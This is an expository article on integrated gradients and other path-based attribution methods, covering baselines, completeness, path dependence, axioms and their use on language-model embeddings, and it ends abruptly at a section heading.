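# Integrated gradients along general paths, and the finite path sums used to explain language models

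## Attribution, baselines and the straight-line method

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a number for its share in the result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which draws a straight line from a neutral input to the real one and adds up the model's gradients along that line. Other paths between the same two inputs give different scores. Researchers have proposed many such paths, several of them for language models, where a straight line runs almost entirely through points that match no word.

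Let F(x) be the model's output as a single number, such as the probability of a label or its logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability). An attribution for one prediction on one input is a list of scores A_1, …, A_n, one for each input feature, where A_i is feature i's share of that output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading the scores as causal effects. The effect of changing a feature in the world depends on how the data came about, and studies that use attributions rarely state their assumptions about this.

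### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The gradient of F at x is the list of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂x_i. Each one measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, F(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, the partial derivatives are the coefficients, and the product w_i × x_i is what feature i adds to the output. Practitioners routinely inspect these products. For a deep network, the gradient is the closest analogue to these coefficients, so multiplying each feature by its partial derivative seems a sensible first attempt at attribution.

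The trouble is that the slope of a deep network differs from place to place. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises by 1, and x is the only variable that could have raised it. But f is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and gradient times input gives x a credit of 2 × 0 = 0.

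Removing features one at a time can also fail when there are two inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network that amounts to 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2), with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there. The gradient is also zero for both inputs. By either test, neither input seems to matter, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

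This flattening, called saturation, also occurs in full-sized models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the same idea, that whole networks saturate on many inputs, so an important feature can have a tiny gradient. How much saturation matters depends on the model. When Shrikumar and colleagues ranked pixels in images of handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they concluded that saturation was probably uncommon on that dataset.

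### The baseline and the straight line

In the ReLU example, the conclusion that x deserves credit depended on a comparison with x = 0. That comparison point is the baseline, written x', which is the neutral input where a path starts. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the cause's absence.

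For a picture, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, because the scores then divide up F(x) itself rather than the difference between two outputs. The baseline should also carry no signal of its own, which a near-zero output doesn't guarantee. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the model's score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that picture would pick up its artefacts. The right baseline depends on the data. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results from the background frequencies of the four letters, and also from averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence.

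Changing the baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey give the example F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 × x_2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct because each explains the same prediction relative to a different baseline.

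Given a baseline and an input, the straight line between them consists of the points x' + α(x − x'), with α running from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns to feature i

A_i = (x_i − x_i') × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. The formula therefore has the same form as coefficient times value in a linear model, with the average partial derivative in place of the coefficient.

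Now apply it to f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2. The point at α is 2α. While α is below 1/2 the point lies below 1, where the slope is 1; once α passes 1/2 the slope is 0. (Exactly at the corner the derivative does not exist, but a single point adds nothing to an integral.) The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so

A = 2 × 1/2 = 1

which is the full rise in the output. In the two-input network, measured from (0, 0), each input has slope 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each receives 1/2.

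In both cases the scores add up to the change in the output. This property is called completeness:

A_1 + … + A_n = F(x) − F(x')

This follows from the chain rule. Along the line, F depends on α alone, and its rate of change is the sum over features of (x_i − x_i') times ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both F(x) − F(x') and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which they say include networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling units. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a finite sum, so the equality holds only approximately.

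Completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the two-input network, the straight-line path gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2, but another path can give 1 and 0, which also satisfy completeness.

The formula predates its use on neural networks. Economists who study cost sharing ask how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants when that cost depends on how much each one demands. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution that averages each participant's marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero. If the demands are treated as features and the cost as the output, this solution is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

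### From numbers to words

Pixels are numbers, so it makes sense to darken one by half, but words can't be scaled this way. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no derivative exists with respect to a token's identity. But the model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and everything after that layer is ordinary arithmetic. Integrated gradients is therefore applied to the embeddings. The baseline is a sequence of vectors, one per token, and the straight line runs from it to the sequence of real embeddings.

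The features in the formula are now single coordinates, so a ten-token sentence with 768 numbers per embedding has 7,680 of them. To get one score per token instead, people usually add up the scores of each token's coordinates. Since this only groups the terms of a sum, the token scores still add up to F(x) − F(x').

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the Alibi software library, uses DistilBERT, a small language model that its developers tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. The tutorial takes three sentences and fills each out to 256 tokens with a padding token. This gives 3 × 256 × 768 coordinate scores, and summing over the last dimension leaves one score per token. The baseline replaces every ordinary word with the padding token but keeps the markers for the start and end of the text, which therefore do not move along the line and score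 exactly 0. The model labels one of the sentences, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", as negative, and F is the probability of that label. The sign of a score is relative to the predicted label, so "dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one.

Recent studies apply the same method to larger models, with changes that affect how to read the scores. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the words that lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. Its F is the difference between the logits of the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment", its baseline is a row of zero vectors, and it averages gradients at 50 points on the line. It also sets the contributions of its own instructions to zero, so the remaining scores need not add up to the full change in F. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026)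 studies models that take both text and images. Its baseline replaces the user's words with padding and the picture with a black image, but keeps the surrounding template. It computes a signed sum for each token but reports each token's share of the total absolute score, which discards the sign.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) scores a token by the Euclidean length of its vector of coordinate scores, instead of summing them. If a token has two coordinates, with scores of +0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 0 and the length is about 0.71. The length includes large effects that cancel in the sum because they have opposite signs. But lengths are never negative, and they do not add up to the change in output.

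Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images, because a black image is a valid image but a row of zero vectors is not a valid text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the zero baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes a zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the mask token, which its model saw in training as a marker for a missing word. Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token and, according to the same paper, never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information.

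Whatever the baseline, a straight line from it to a word's embedding will practically never pass through the embedding of another word, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that since a language model learns to work with the embeddings of real words, its gradients at points far from any word may be a poor guide to its behaviour. The straight-line method also changes all the words at once. Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the sentences along the way may therefore mean nothing, or something quite different from the original.

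*Jacobian Scopes* reports a case where inputs unlike real text seem to distort the scores. The gradients were large near the zero baseline, so the part of the line least like real text dominated the integral. Tokens early in the text received outsized scores, and "Columbia", the word that settled the meaning, was hard to pick out. The paper concludes that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs". That conclusion is broad for a setup that used a zero baseline and scored tokens by vector length instead of by sum. Some of the trouble may come from those choices rather than from the straight line.

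There is also evidence that language models can make sense of points between words. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) fed language models embeddings that lay between those of two words. When asked to repeat a blend of "apples" and "bananas", the models showed no sign of reading it as a third word. They treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether they said it meowed depended on its position along the line between the two. However, these lines joined related words. A line that starts at a zero vector or at padding gives a model much less information, and most of the alternative paths for text are meant to stay closer to real words than the straight line does.

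### Testing a ranking by masking words

Completeness is a check on the accounting, and it cannot show whether the top-scoring words are the ones that the model relied on. For that, researchers usually remove words and watch the probability of the predicted label. The three common measures all start from the words with the highest scores, often the top 20 per cent:

- Comprehensiveness is the original probability minus the probability after deleting the top words; higher is better.
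- Sufficiency is the original probability minus the probability when only the top words remain; lower is better.
- Log-odds is the logarithm of the probability after replacing the top words with padding, divided by the original probability; lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Deleting the two top-ranked words lowers the probability to 0.60, and keeping only those two words gives 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. If replacing the two words with padding has the same effect as deleting them, the log-odds score is ln(0.60/0.90), or about −0.41.

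The first two measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Sanyal and Ren swap the two probabilities in their formula for comprehensiveness, but their tables follow the original sign. The name "log-odds" comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who erased pixels and measured the change in the log-odds between two classes. The version for text keeps only the predicted class. If the example above had two classes, the true change in log-odds would be about −1.79.

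These measures concern what DeYoung and colleagues call faithfulness (whether the model relied on the words) rather than plausibility (whether people find the choice of words convincing). A method can do better on one and worse on the other. On movie reviews, they compared attention weights, which a model uses internally to combine its tokens, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Attention agreed better with the human markings (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect) but did worse on comprehensiveness averaged over several cut-offs (0.129 against 0.187, with a random ranking at 0.058).

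## The integral along an arbitrary path

Masking tests compare attribution methods by how they rank features. When two methods share a baseline and differ only in their path, their rankings can differ only because the two integrals divide the same total differently among the features. For functions of two features, a few lines of calculus are enough to find how the total is divided and what the division depends on.

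### The general formula

Let g be a path from the baseline to the input, so that g(0) = x' and g(1) = x, and let g_i(t) be the value of feature i at point t of the journey. A path method gives feature i the score

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (g(t)) × dg_i/dt dt

If we divide the path into many short steps, then in each step the slope of F in feature i times the change in that feature is roughly what the change adds to the output. Adding these products over all the steps approximates A_i. On the straight line, each feature changes at the constant rate dg_i/dt = x_i − x_i', and taking that constant outside the integral gives the formula for integrated gradients.

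Sundararajan and colleagues require a smooth path, although one of the three paths in their illustration has a corner. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, therefore read "smooth" as piecewise smooth, meaning that the path consists of smooth pieces joined end to end. They also require the path to be monotone, meaning that each coordinate only rises or only falls along it. Sundararajan and colleagues mention this condition but leave it out of their formal definition.

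A path with corners can be a staircase, which changes one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value. Since only one feature changes on each leg, the whole change in F along that leg is attributed to that feature. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that these attributions can be computed without gradients, by evaluating F at each corner and subtracting consecutive values.

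### Why the scores add up, and when they don't

The chain-rule argument for completeness on the straight line carries over to every path. The output now changes at the rate

dF(g(t))/dt = ∂F/∂x_1 × dg_1/dt + … + ∂F/∂x_n × dg_n/dt

with all the partial derivatives taken at g(t). Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x') on the left and A_1 + … + A_n on the right. This is the gradient theorem, which extends the fundamental theorem of calculus from intervals to curves.

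The textbook version of the theorem assumes that F has continuous partial derivatives everywhere. Networks with ReLU or max units have kinks, so they don't meet this condition. Sundararajan and colleagues use a weaker condition, that F is continuous and is differentiable except on a set of zero volume ("almost everywhere"). Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough.

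Their first counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 without a jump. It is unrelated to staircase paths. The function equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and the construction continues forever. The flat stretches have total length 1, so the derivative is 0 at almost every point and its integral is 0. But the function rises by 1, so completeness fails by that full amount.

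The second counterexample, max(x, y), is closer to what networks contain. It is differentiable everywhere in the plane except on the line x = y, which has no area. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line, so the partial derivatives that the formula needs do not exist at any point on the path.

Lerma and Lucas repair the theorem with two conditions:

- F is Lipschitz, which means that for some constant K the outputs at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points.
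- F is differentiable at g(t) for almost every t, so that the path meets the kinks only on a set of moments with total length zero.

The first condition excludes Cantor's staircase. After n rounds of its construction, the function rises by 1/2ⁿ across each remaining piece of width 1/3ⁿ, so its average slope there is (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit. The second condition excludes the diagonal of max(x, y). Under both conditions the proof is short. A smooth path has bounded speed, so F(g(t)) is a Lipschitz function of t, and every Lipschitz function is the integral of its derivative. The chain rule gives that derivative at almost every t.

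Networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max units are always Lipschitz, so in practice only the second condition can fail. A path usually crosses kinks only at isolated points, as the straight line does in the ReLU examples of the previous section, and these points don't affect the integral. The condition can fail when features tie. For example, if two pixels are equally bright and the baseline is a black image, the pixels stay equal along the whole straight line, so a unit that returns the larger of the two is at its kink throughout.

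Software will still produce a number in that case, because libraries assign a slope to each kink by convention, usually 0 for ReLU at 0. If a programmer writes max(x_1, x_2) as x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2), the computed slopes on the diagonal are 0 for x_1 and 1 for x_2, so the scores along it from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 0 and 1. Writing the same function as x_1 + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) gives 1 and 0. Both pairs sum to 1, the change in the function, so a completeness check would not reveal that the scores depend on the convention.

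A decision tree breaks the first condition. Its output jumps at each split and is flat in between, so every gradient is 0 and the integral gives every feature a score of 0. Ward and colleagues describe Merrill and colleagues' Generalized Integrated Gradients (2019) as an extension of the straight-line method to functions with such jumps, rather than a new path. When the line crosses a split, the method credits the feature responsible for that split.

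### The speed of travel makes no difference

The function g specifies both the path and how fast the features move along it. The speed doesn't affect the scores, because moving twice as fast doubles each feature's rate of movement but halves the time taken. Changing the speed means replacing t with h(s), where h rises from 0 to 1 as s does. Each feature's rate of movement becomes dg_i/dt × dh/ds, and since dh/ds × ds = dt, the integral over s equals the original integral over t.

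Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, conclude that the scores for a monotone path depend only on the set of points on the path. Pausing along the way doesn't change the scores. Travelling back from the input to the baseline through the same points flips the sign of every score, which is consistent with the output changing by the opposite amount.

Changing the speed of one feature relative to another, however, can change the scores. The paths (t, t) and (t², t²) both trace the diagonal of the unit square, so they give equal scores for any function that meets the conditions above. The path (t, t²) keeps the second feature below the first between the endpoints, so it passes through different points and can give different scores.

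### One total, many divisions

A hiker who climbs from a valley to a summit gains the same height on every trail. Suppose the hiker records the height gained by moving east separately from the height gained by moving north. These two totals correspond to the scores A_1 and A_2. The trail affects how the height is divided between them, because the slope to the east varies from place to place.

The full list of partial derivatives is the gradient of F, so its integral along a path depends only on the endpoints. A_1 uses only the first entry. Cheng (2026) explains in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* that the integral of a single entry can also depend on the path between them.

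The simplest example is F = x_1 × x_2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. The slope in x_1 is x_2, and the slope in x_2 is x_1.

On the straight line (t, t), both slopes equal t and both features move at rate 1, so each score is ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. On the curve (t, t²), the first feature moves at rate 1 while its slope is t², and the second moves at rate 2t while its slope is t:

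A_1 = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

A_2 = ∫₀¹ t × 2t dt = 2/3

On the staircase path that moves x_1 first, x_2 stays at 0 while x_1 goes from 0 to 1, so the product stays at 0 and the attribution to x_1 is 0. Then x_2 goes from 0 to 1 with x_1 fixed at 1, so the product rises to 1 and the attribution to x_2 is 1. Moving x_2 first reverses the attributions.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | A_1 | A_2 |
|---|---|---|
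| Straight line (t, t) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve (t, t²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Staircase, x_1 first | 0 | 1 |
| Staircase, x_2 first | 1 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy completeness. In this example, the feature that changes later gets more of the attribution because the other feature is already large by then. Delaying x_2 further, with the path (t, t⁹), gives 1/10 to x_1 and 9/10 to x_2.

Such differences matter when people act on the scores. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Manufacturing controls the amount, procurement negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. Between two quarters the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90.

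Gradient times input multiplies each change by the slope at the final values, which gives scores that add up to 130.5 instead of 86. Path methods give scores that add up to 86, but how that total is divided among the variables depends on the path. The straight-line row below comes from Sun and Sundararajan's formula for a product of three variables, and the staircase rows come from changing the variables in the stated order.

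| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the final values × change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Straight line | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |
| Staircase: amount, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Staircase: exchange rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |

The manufacturing department is responsible for 1 unit of extra spending on one path and 18 on another. If bonuses depended on these figures, the choice of path would affect the department's pay.

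### A change of scale can change the path

Which path is straight depends on how the data record each feature, so the straight line is not a neutral choice. In the earlier example F = x_1 × x_2, suppose that x_2 is the area of a square plot of land. If the data recorded the length of the plot's side, u, instead, then x_2 = u² and the same model would be x_1 × u². The straight line in the new features is x_1 = t, u = t, which is the curve (t, t²) in the original features. Integrated gradients along this curve gives 1/3 to x_1 and 2/3 to x_2 instead of 1/2 to each, even though the model, the baseline and the input describe the same situation in both cases.

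Ward and colleagues state that any non-linear transformation of a feature in effect alters the path. Taking the logarithm of income does so, for example, but switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not, because it only stretches and shifts the scale, so a straight line stays straight. Staircases are unaffected even by non-linear transformations, because each leg takes one feature from its old value to its new one, and the change in F is the same whatever scale the feature has.

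Some paths even depend on the units of measurement. The serial cost sharing path, for example, raises all features at the same absolute rate and stops each one when it reaches its final value. For x_1 × x_2 with input (1, 3), it follows the diagonal to (1, 1), which adds 1/2 to each feature's score, and then moves x_2 alone, which adds another 2 to the score of x_2. The final scores are 1/2 and 5/2. If the first feature's unit were a third as large, the input would be (3, 3), the path would be a straight line, and the scores would be 3/2 each.

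The question of scale arises in this form for tables of measurements, where whoever prepared the data may have taken logarithms for reasons unrelated to attribution. It hardly arises for word embeddings, because training fixes the coordinates and users don't choose the units.

### The area between two paths

In the example x_1 × x_2, the scores are areas, which Lerma and Lucas use to illustrate the effect of a bent path. The function's slope in x_1 is x_2, the height of the path, so A_1 is the area under the path and A_2 is the area above it within the unit square. Bending the path can transfer area from one feature to the other, but their sum stays 1.

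A similar relation holds for any smooth function of two features. Take two monotone paths with the same endpoints, on which both features rise, and let one path lie above the other. At each value of x_1, let U(x_1) be the height of the upper path and L(x_1) the height of the lower one. (Where a path runs vertically, x_1 stands still and A_1 gains nothing, so vertical stretches play no part.) The difference between the two scores for the first feature is

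A_1(upper) − A_1(lower) = ∫ [∂F/∂x_1 (x_1, U(x_1)) − ∂F/∂x_1 (x_1, L(x_1))] dx_1

The bracket compares the same slope at two heights, one directly above the other. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this difference is the integral, from the lower height to the upper, of the rate at which the slope changes with x_2. That rate is the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x_1∂x_2. Substituting it gives

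A_1(upper) − A_1(lower) = ∬ ∂²F/∂x_1∂x_2 dx_1 dx_2

where the double integral covers the region between the paths. This is Green's theorem for a region of simple shape, and the theorem itself covers regions of other shapes too. Where two paths cross, the pieces on either side of the crossing count with opposite signs. Because of completeness, whatever A_1 gains A_2 loses.

For x_1 × x_2 the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the formula reduces to the area between the paths. The region between the diagonal and the curve (t, t²) has area 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so A_1 is 1/6 lower in the second row of the table than in the first. The two staircases enclose the whole square, so their scores differ by 1.

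The mixed derivative measures interaction, or how much the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. If its absolute value never exceeds M, two paths that enclose an area S give scores that differ by at most M × S for either feature. Small detours therefore have small effects in a smooth model, and detours have no effect where the features do not interact.

That last case covers every additively separable function, F = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2), because its mixed derivative is 0. Each feature's score is then f_i(x_i) − f_i(x_i') on every path. The scores can therefore be independent of the path even when the model is highly non-linear. For example, x_1² + x_2³ is non-linear in both features, but every path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) gives scores of 1 and 8.

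Cheng proves the result for any number of features, in a study of why a ranking system places one item above another, with the lower-ranked item as the baseline. A surface bounded by the paths replaces the area between them, and the mixed derivatives of F with respect to feature i and each other feature contribute. For smooth functions on a rectangular domain, Cheng also proves the converse: if, for every pair of endpoints, each feature's score is the same on every path between them, then F is additively separable.

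The theorem also applies to single features. In x_1 × x_2 + x_3², the third feature does not interact with the other two, so its score does not depend on the path, although theirs do. In a language model, few words are likely to be free of such interactions. The effect of "not", for example, depends on what follows it.

The formula with the double integral requires F to have continuous second derivatives, so it can give a wrong answer for a ReLU network. For example, the scores for the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2) from the previous section depend on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The staircase that moves x_1 first gives scores of 1 and 0, and the one that moves x_2 first gives 0 and 1. Applied here, the double integral would wrongly give a difference of 0, because the network is piecewise linear and its mixed derivative is 0 wherever it exists. The difference comes entirely from the kink,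 where the slope in x_1 drops abruptly from 1 to 0. The earlier formula, which compares slopes at two heights, still gives the correct difference.

### When one feature is the bottleneck

Kinks can also make it hard to say what the right scores are. Sundararajan and colleagues consider F = min(x_1, x_2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). F could be the output of a product that needs equal amounts of two ingredients, so 1 unit of the first and 3 of the second give an output of 1.

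The straight line is (t, 3t). Along it x_1 is always the smaller value, so F = x_1, the slope is 1 in x_1 and 0 in x_2, and integrated gradients gives x_1 all the credit. If a staircase path increases x_1 first, F stays at 0 until x_2 starts to increase, so x_2 gets all the credit. The other staircase gives it all to x_1. Averaging the two staircases, which economists call the Shapley-Shubik method, gives each input 1/2.

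At the input, a little more of the first ingredient would raise output while a little more of the second would not, which supports the straight line's result. But starting from nothing, neither ingredient alone could have produced any output, which supports an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". A curved path can give scores between these two results. On (t, 3t²), the second ingredient is scarcer until t = 1/3, so the first scores 2/3 and the second 1/3.

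The scores from the straight line can also be unstable. At (1, 1.01), x_1 still gets all the credit, but at (1.01, 1) it all goes to x_2, though the output is 1 in both cases. At (1, 1), the line runs along the kink and the scores are undefined. Averaging the scores from the two staircases gives 1/2 to each variable for all three inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be overly sensitive in this way when a network contains ReLU or max units. They also show that if the gradient of F is Lipschitz, the scores can change only at a limited rate as the input changes.

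The conflict does not arise for x_1 × x_2, because averaging the staircase scores (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2), the same scores as the straight line. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and input only if F is the sum of an additively separable function and a multilinear one (a sum of products, none of which contains the same feature twice). Few deep networks compute functions of this form.

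Staircases also have practical drawbacks. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a single staircase through the 10,000 features of a 100 by 100 pixel image takes 10,000 calls to the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. The corners also mix features from the input with features from the baseline, which can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ward and colleagues prefer the straight line because they expect it to stay closer to the data in almost all cases.

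### Paths that double back

All the paths so far are monotone, so a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input stays constant along the path and scores 0. Completeness alone does not guarantee this.

Take F = x_1 × x_2 once more, now from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Only x_1 changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The one monotone route is the straight line, which gives x_1 a score of 1. But consider a path that goes round the other three sides of the unit square:

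1. From (0, 1) to (0, 0), x_2 falls while x_1 is 0. The output stays at 0.
2. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), x_1 rises while x_2 is 0. The output stays at 0.
3. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), x_2 rises while x_1 is 1. The output rises to 1, and x_2 takes the credit.

The scores are 0 for x_1 and 1 for x_2, even though x_1 is the only feature that differs from the baseline. By Green's theorem, one unit of credit moves from x_1 to x_2 because the detour and the direct route enclose an area of 1.

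Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness alone ensures a non-zero score when a single feature differs from the baseline and the output changes. Lundstrom and colleagues correct this, noting that the argument works for monotone paths but not for path methods in general. They also give a case where a score has the wrong sign. The same product gives x_1 a score of 1 and x_2 a score of −1 along the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). The output is 0 at both ends, and raising either feature never lowers it anywhere in the square.

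The scores can also be arbitrarily large. If a path goes clockwise around the square n times before taking the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each circuit moves one unit of credit from x_2 to x_1. The scores are then 1/2 + n and 1/2 − n, which still add up to 1.

Requiring monotone paths would prevent all of this, but the requirement is not always practical. When researchers attribute an output to neurons inside a network, the path consists of the neurons' activations as the input moves from the baseline to its final value. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this path may not be monotone, since an activation can rise and then fall even while the input moves in a straight line.

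## Whether axioms single out one path

Every path that meets the conditions for completeness divides the same total, so choosing one path needs a further reason. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could supply it. A large drop in the model's score after someone alters the top-ranked pixels should mean that the ranking is good, but it may only mean that the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have, and made two claims:

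- The path claim: path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness.
- The straight-line claim: integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

Later work found a gap in each claim and closed it by adding axioms. How useful the repaired claims are to someone explaining a text depends on whether that person has reason to accept the added axioms.

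### What each axiom requires

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. For example, x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) are the same function, so it must not matter which formula a programmer uses.
- Linearity: the scores for a × F + b × G are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. If a classifier averages the outputs of two networks, each feature's score is the average of its scores in the two.
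- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores 0. If F(x_1, x_2) = x_1², then x_2 scores 0.
- Completeness: as before, the scores add up to the change in the output, such as 0.8 when the probability of a label rises from 0.1 to 0.9.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal baseline values and equal input values, they get equal scores. In a model that applies a sigmoid to x_1 + x_2, two features that both go from 0 to 1 must score the same.

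A path method satisfies the first four axioms if its integrals exist and its path does not depend on the model. This is because the gradient depends only on the function, integration is linear, and a slope of zero adds nothing to the integral.

Implementation invariance excludes some well-known methods. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a network's layers, and they replace the gradient with the change over one large step. The chain rule does not hold for such steps, so the scores can depend on how the layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks at the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0):

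ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The two networks give the same output for every input, since both return 0 whenever x_1 is below 1. Integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each give different scores for the two networks.

### A theorem about costs

Linearity and dummy together imply that feature i's score can depend only on the baseline, the input and ∂F/∂x_i, as Lundstrom and colleagues note. Suppose two models F and G have the same partial derivative in feature i everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on feature i, so dummy gives that feature a score of 0 in F − G, and linearity makes its scores in F and G equal. This makes the path claim plausible but does not prove it, because there might be other ways to turn a derivative's values into a score than integrating them along a path.

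For a proof, Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about cost sharing. In Friedman's setting, F is a cost, the features are demands and the scores are shares of the cost. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing.
- The cost has continuous partial derivatives and never falls when a demand rises.
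- No share is negative.

Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone paths, meaning a weighted average of the attributions from several such paths between the same two points. The weights may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on F. A simple example is the average of the attributions from the two staircases for x_1 × x_2. Any average of methods that satisfy these axioms also satisfies them. For example, if two sets of scores both add up to F(x) − F(x'), so does their average.

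Neural networks don't fit these assumptions. Their outputs can fall as a feature rises, so scores must be allowed to be negative. But without a ban on negative scores, nothing excludes paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues use the path from the previous section as a counterexample. It takes the long way round the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and gives x_2 a score of −1 for x_1 × x_2. Integrating along this path satisfies all four axioms, as integrating along any fixed path does. Every monotone path between the same endpoints keeps x_2 at 0, so the product stays at 0 and both features score 0. Any average of monotone paths gives the same scores, so the doubling-back method lies outside the class that Friedman's theorem describes.

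The path claim is false if "path methods" means ensembles of monotone paths, the only reading the theorem could support. If the term also covers paths that double back, the counterexample no longer applies, but the claim is left without a proof.

Two later papers borrowed results from cost sharing and ran into the same difficulty. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) claimed that only path methods satisfy linearity, dummy, completeness and an axiom about units of measurement. Lundstrom and colleagues answer with a path that goes once around the unit square and then along its diagonal, scaled to fit the user's baseline and input. Although x_1 × x_2² never decreases as either input increases within the square, this path gives x_1 a score of −2/3 and x_2 a score of 5/3.

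In the other paper, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) claimed that any method satisfying linearity and the units axiom amounts to the difference between two cost-sharing solutions. The counterexample has one feature, which the method scores as F(x') − F(x). This method satisfies both axioms but assigns a negative share whenever the cost rises.

### Ruling out paths that double back

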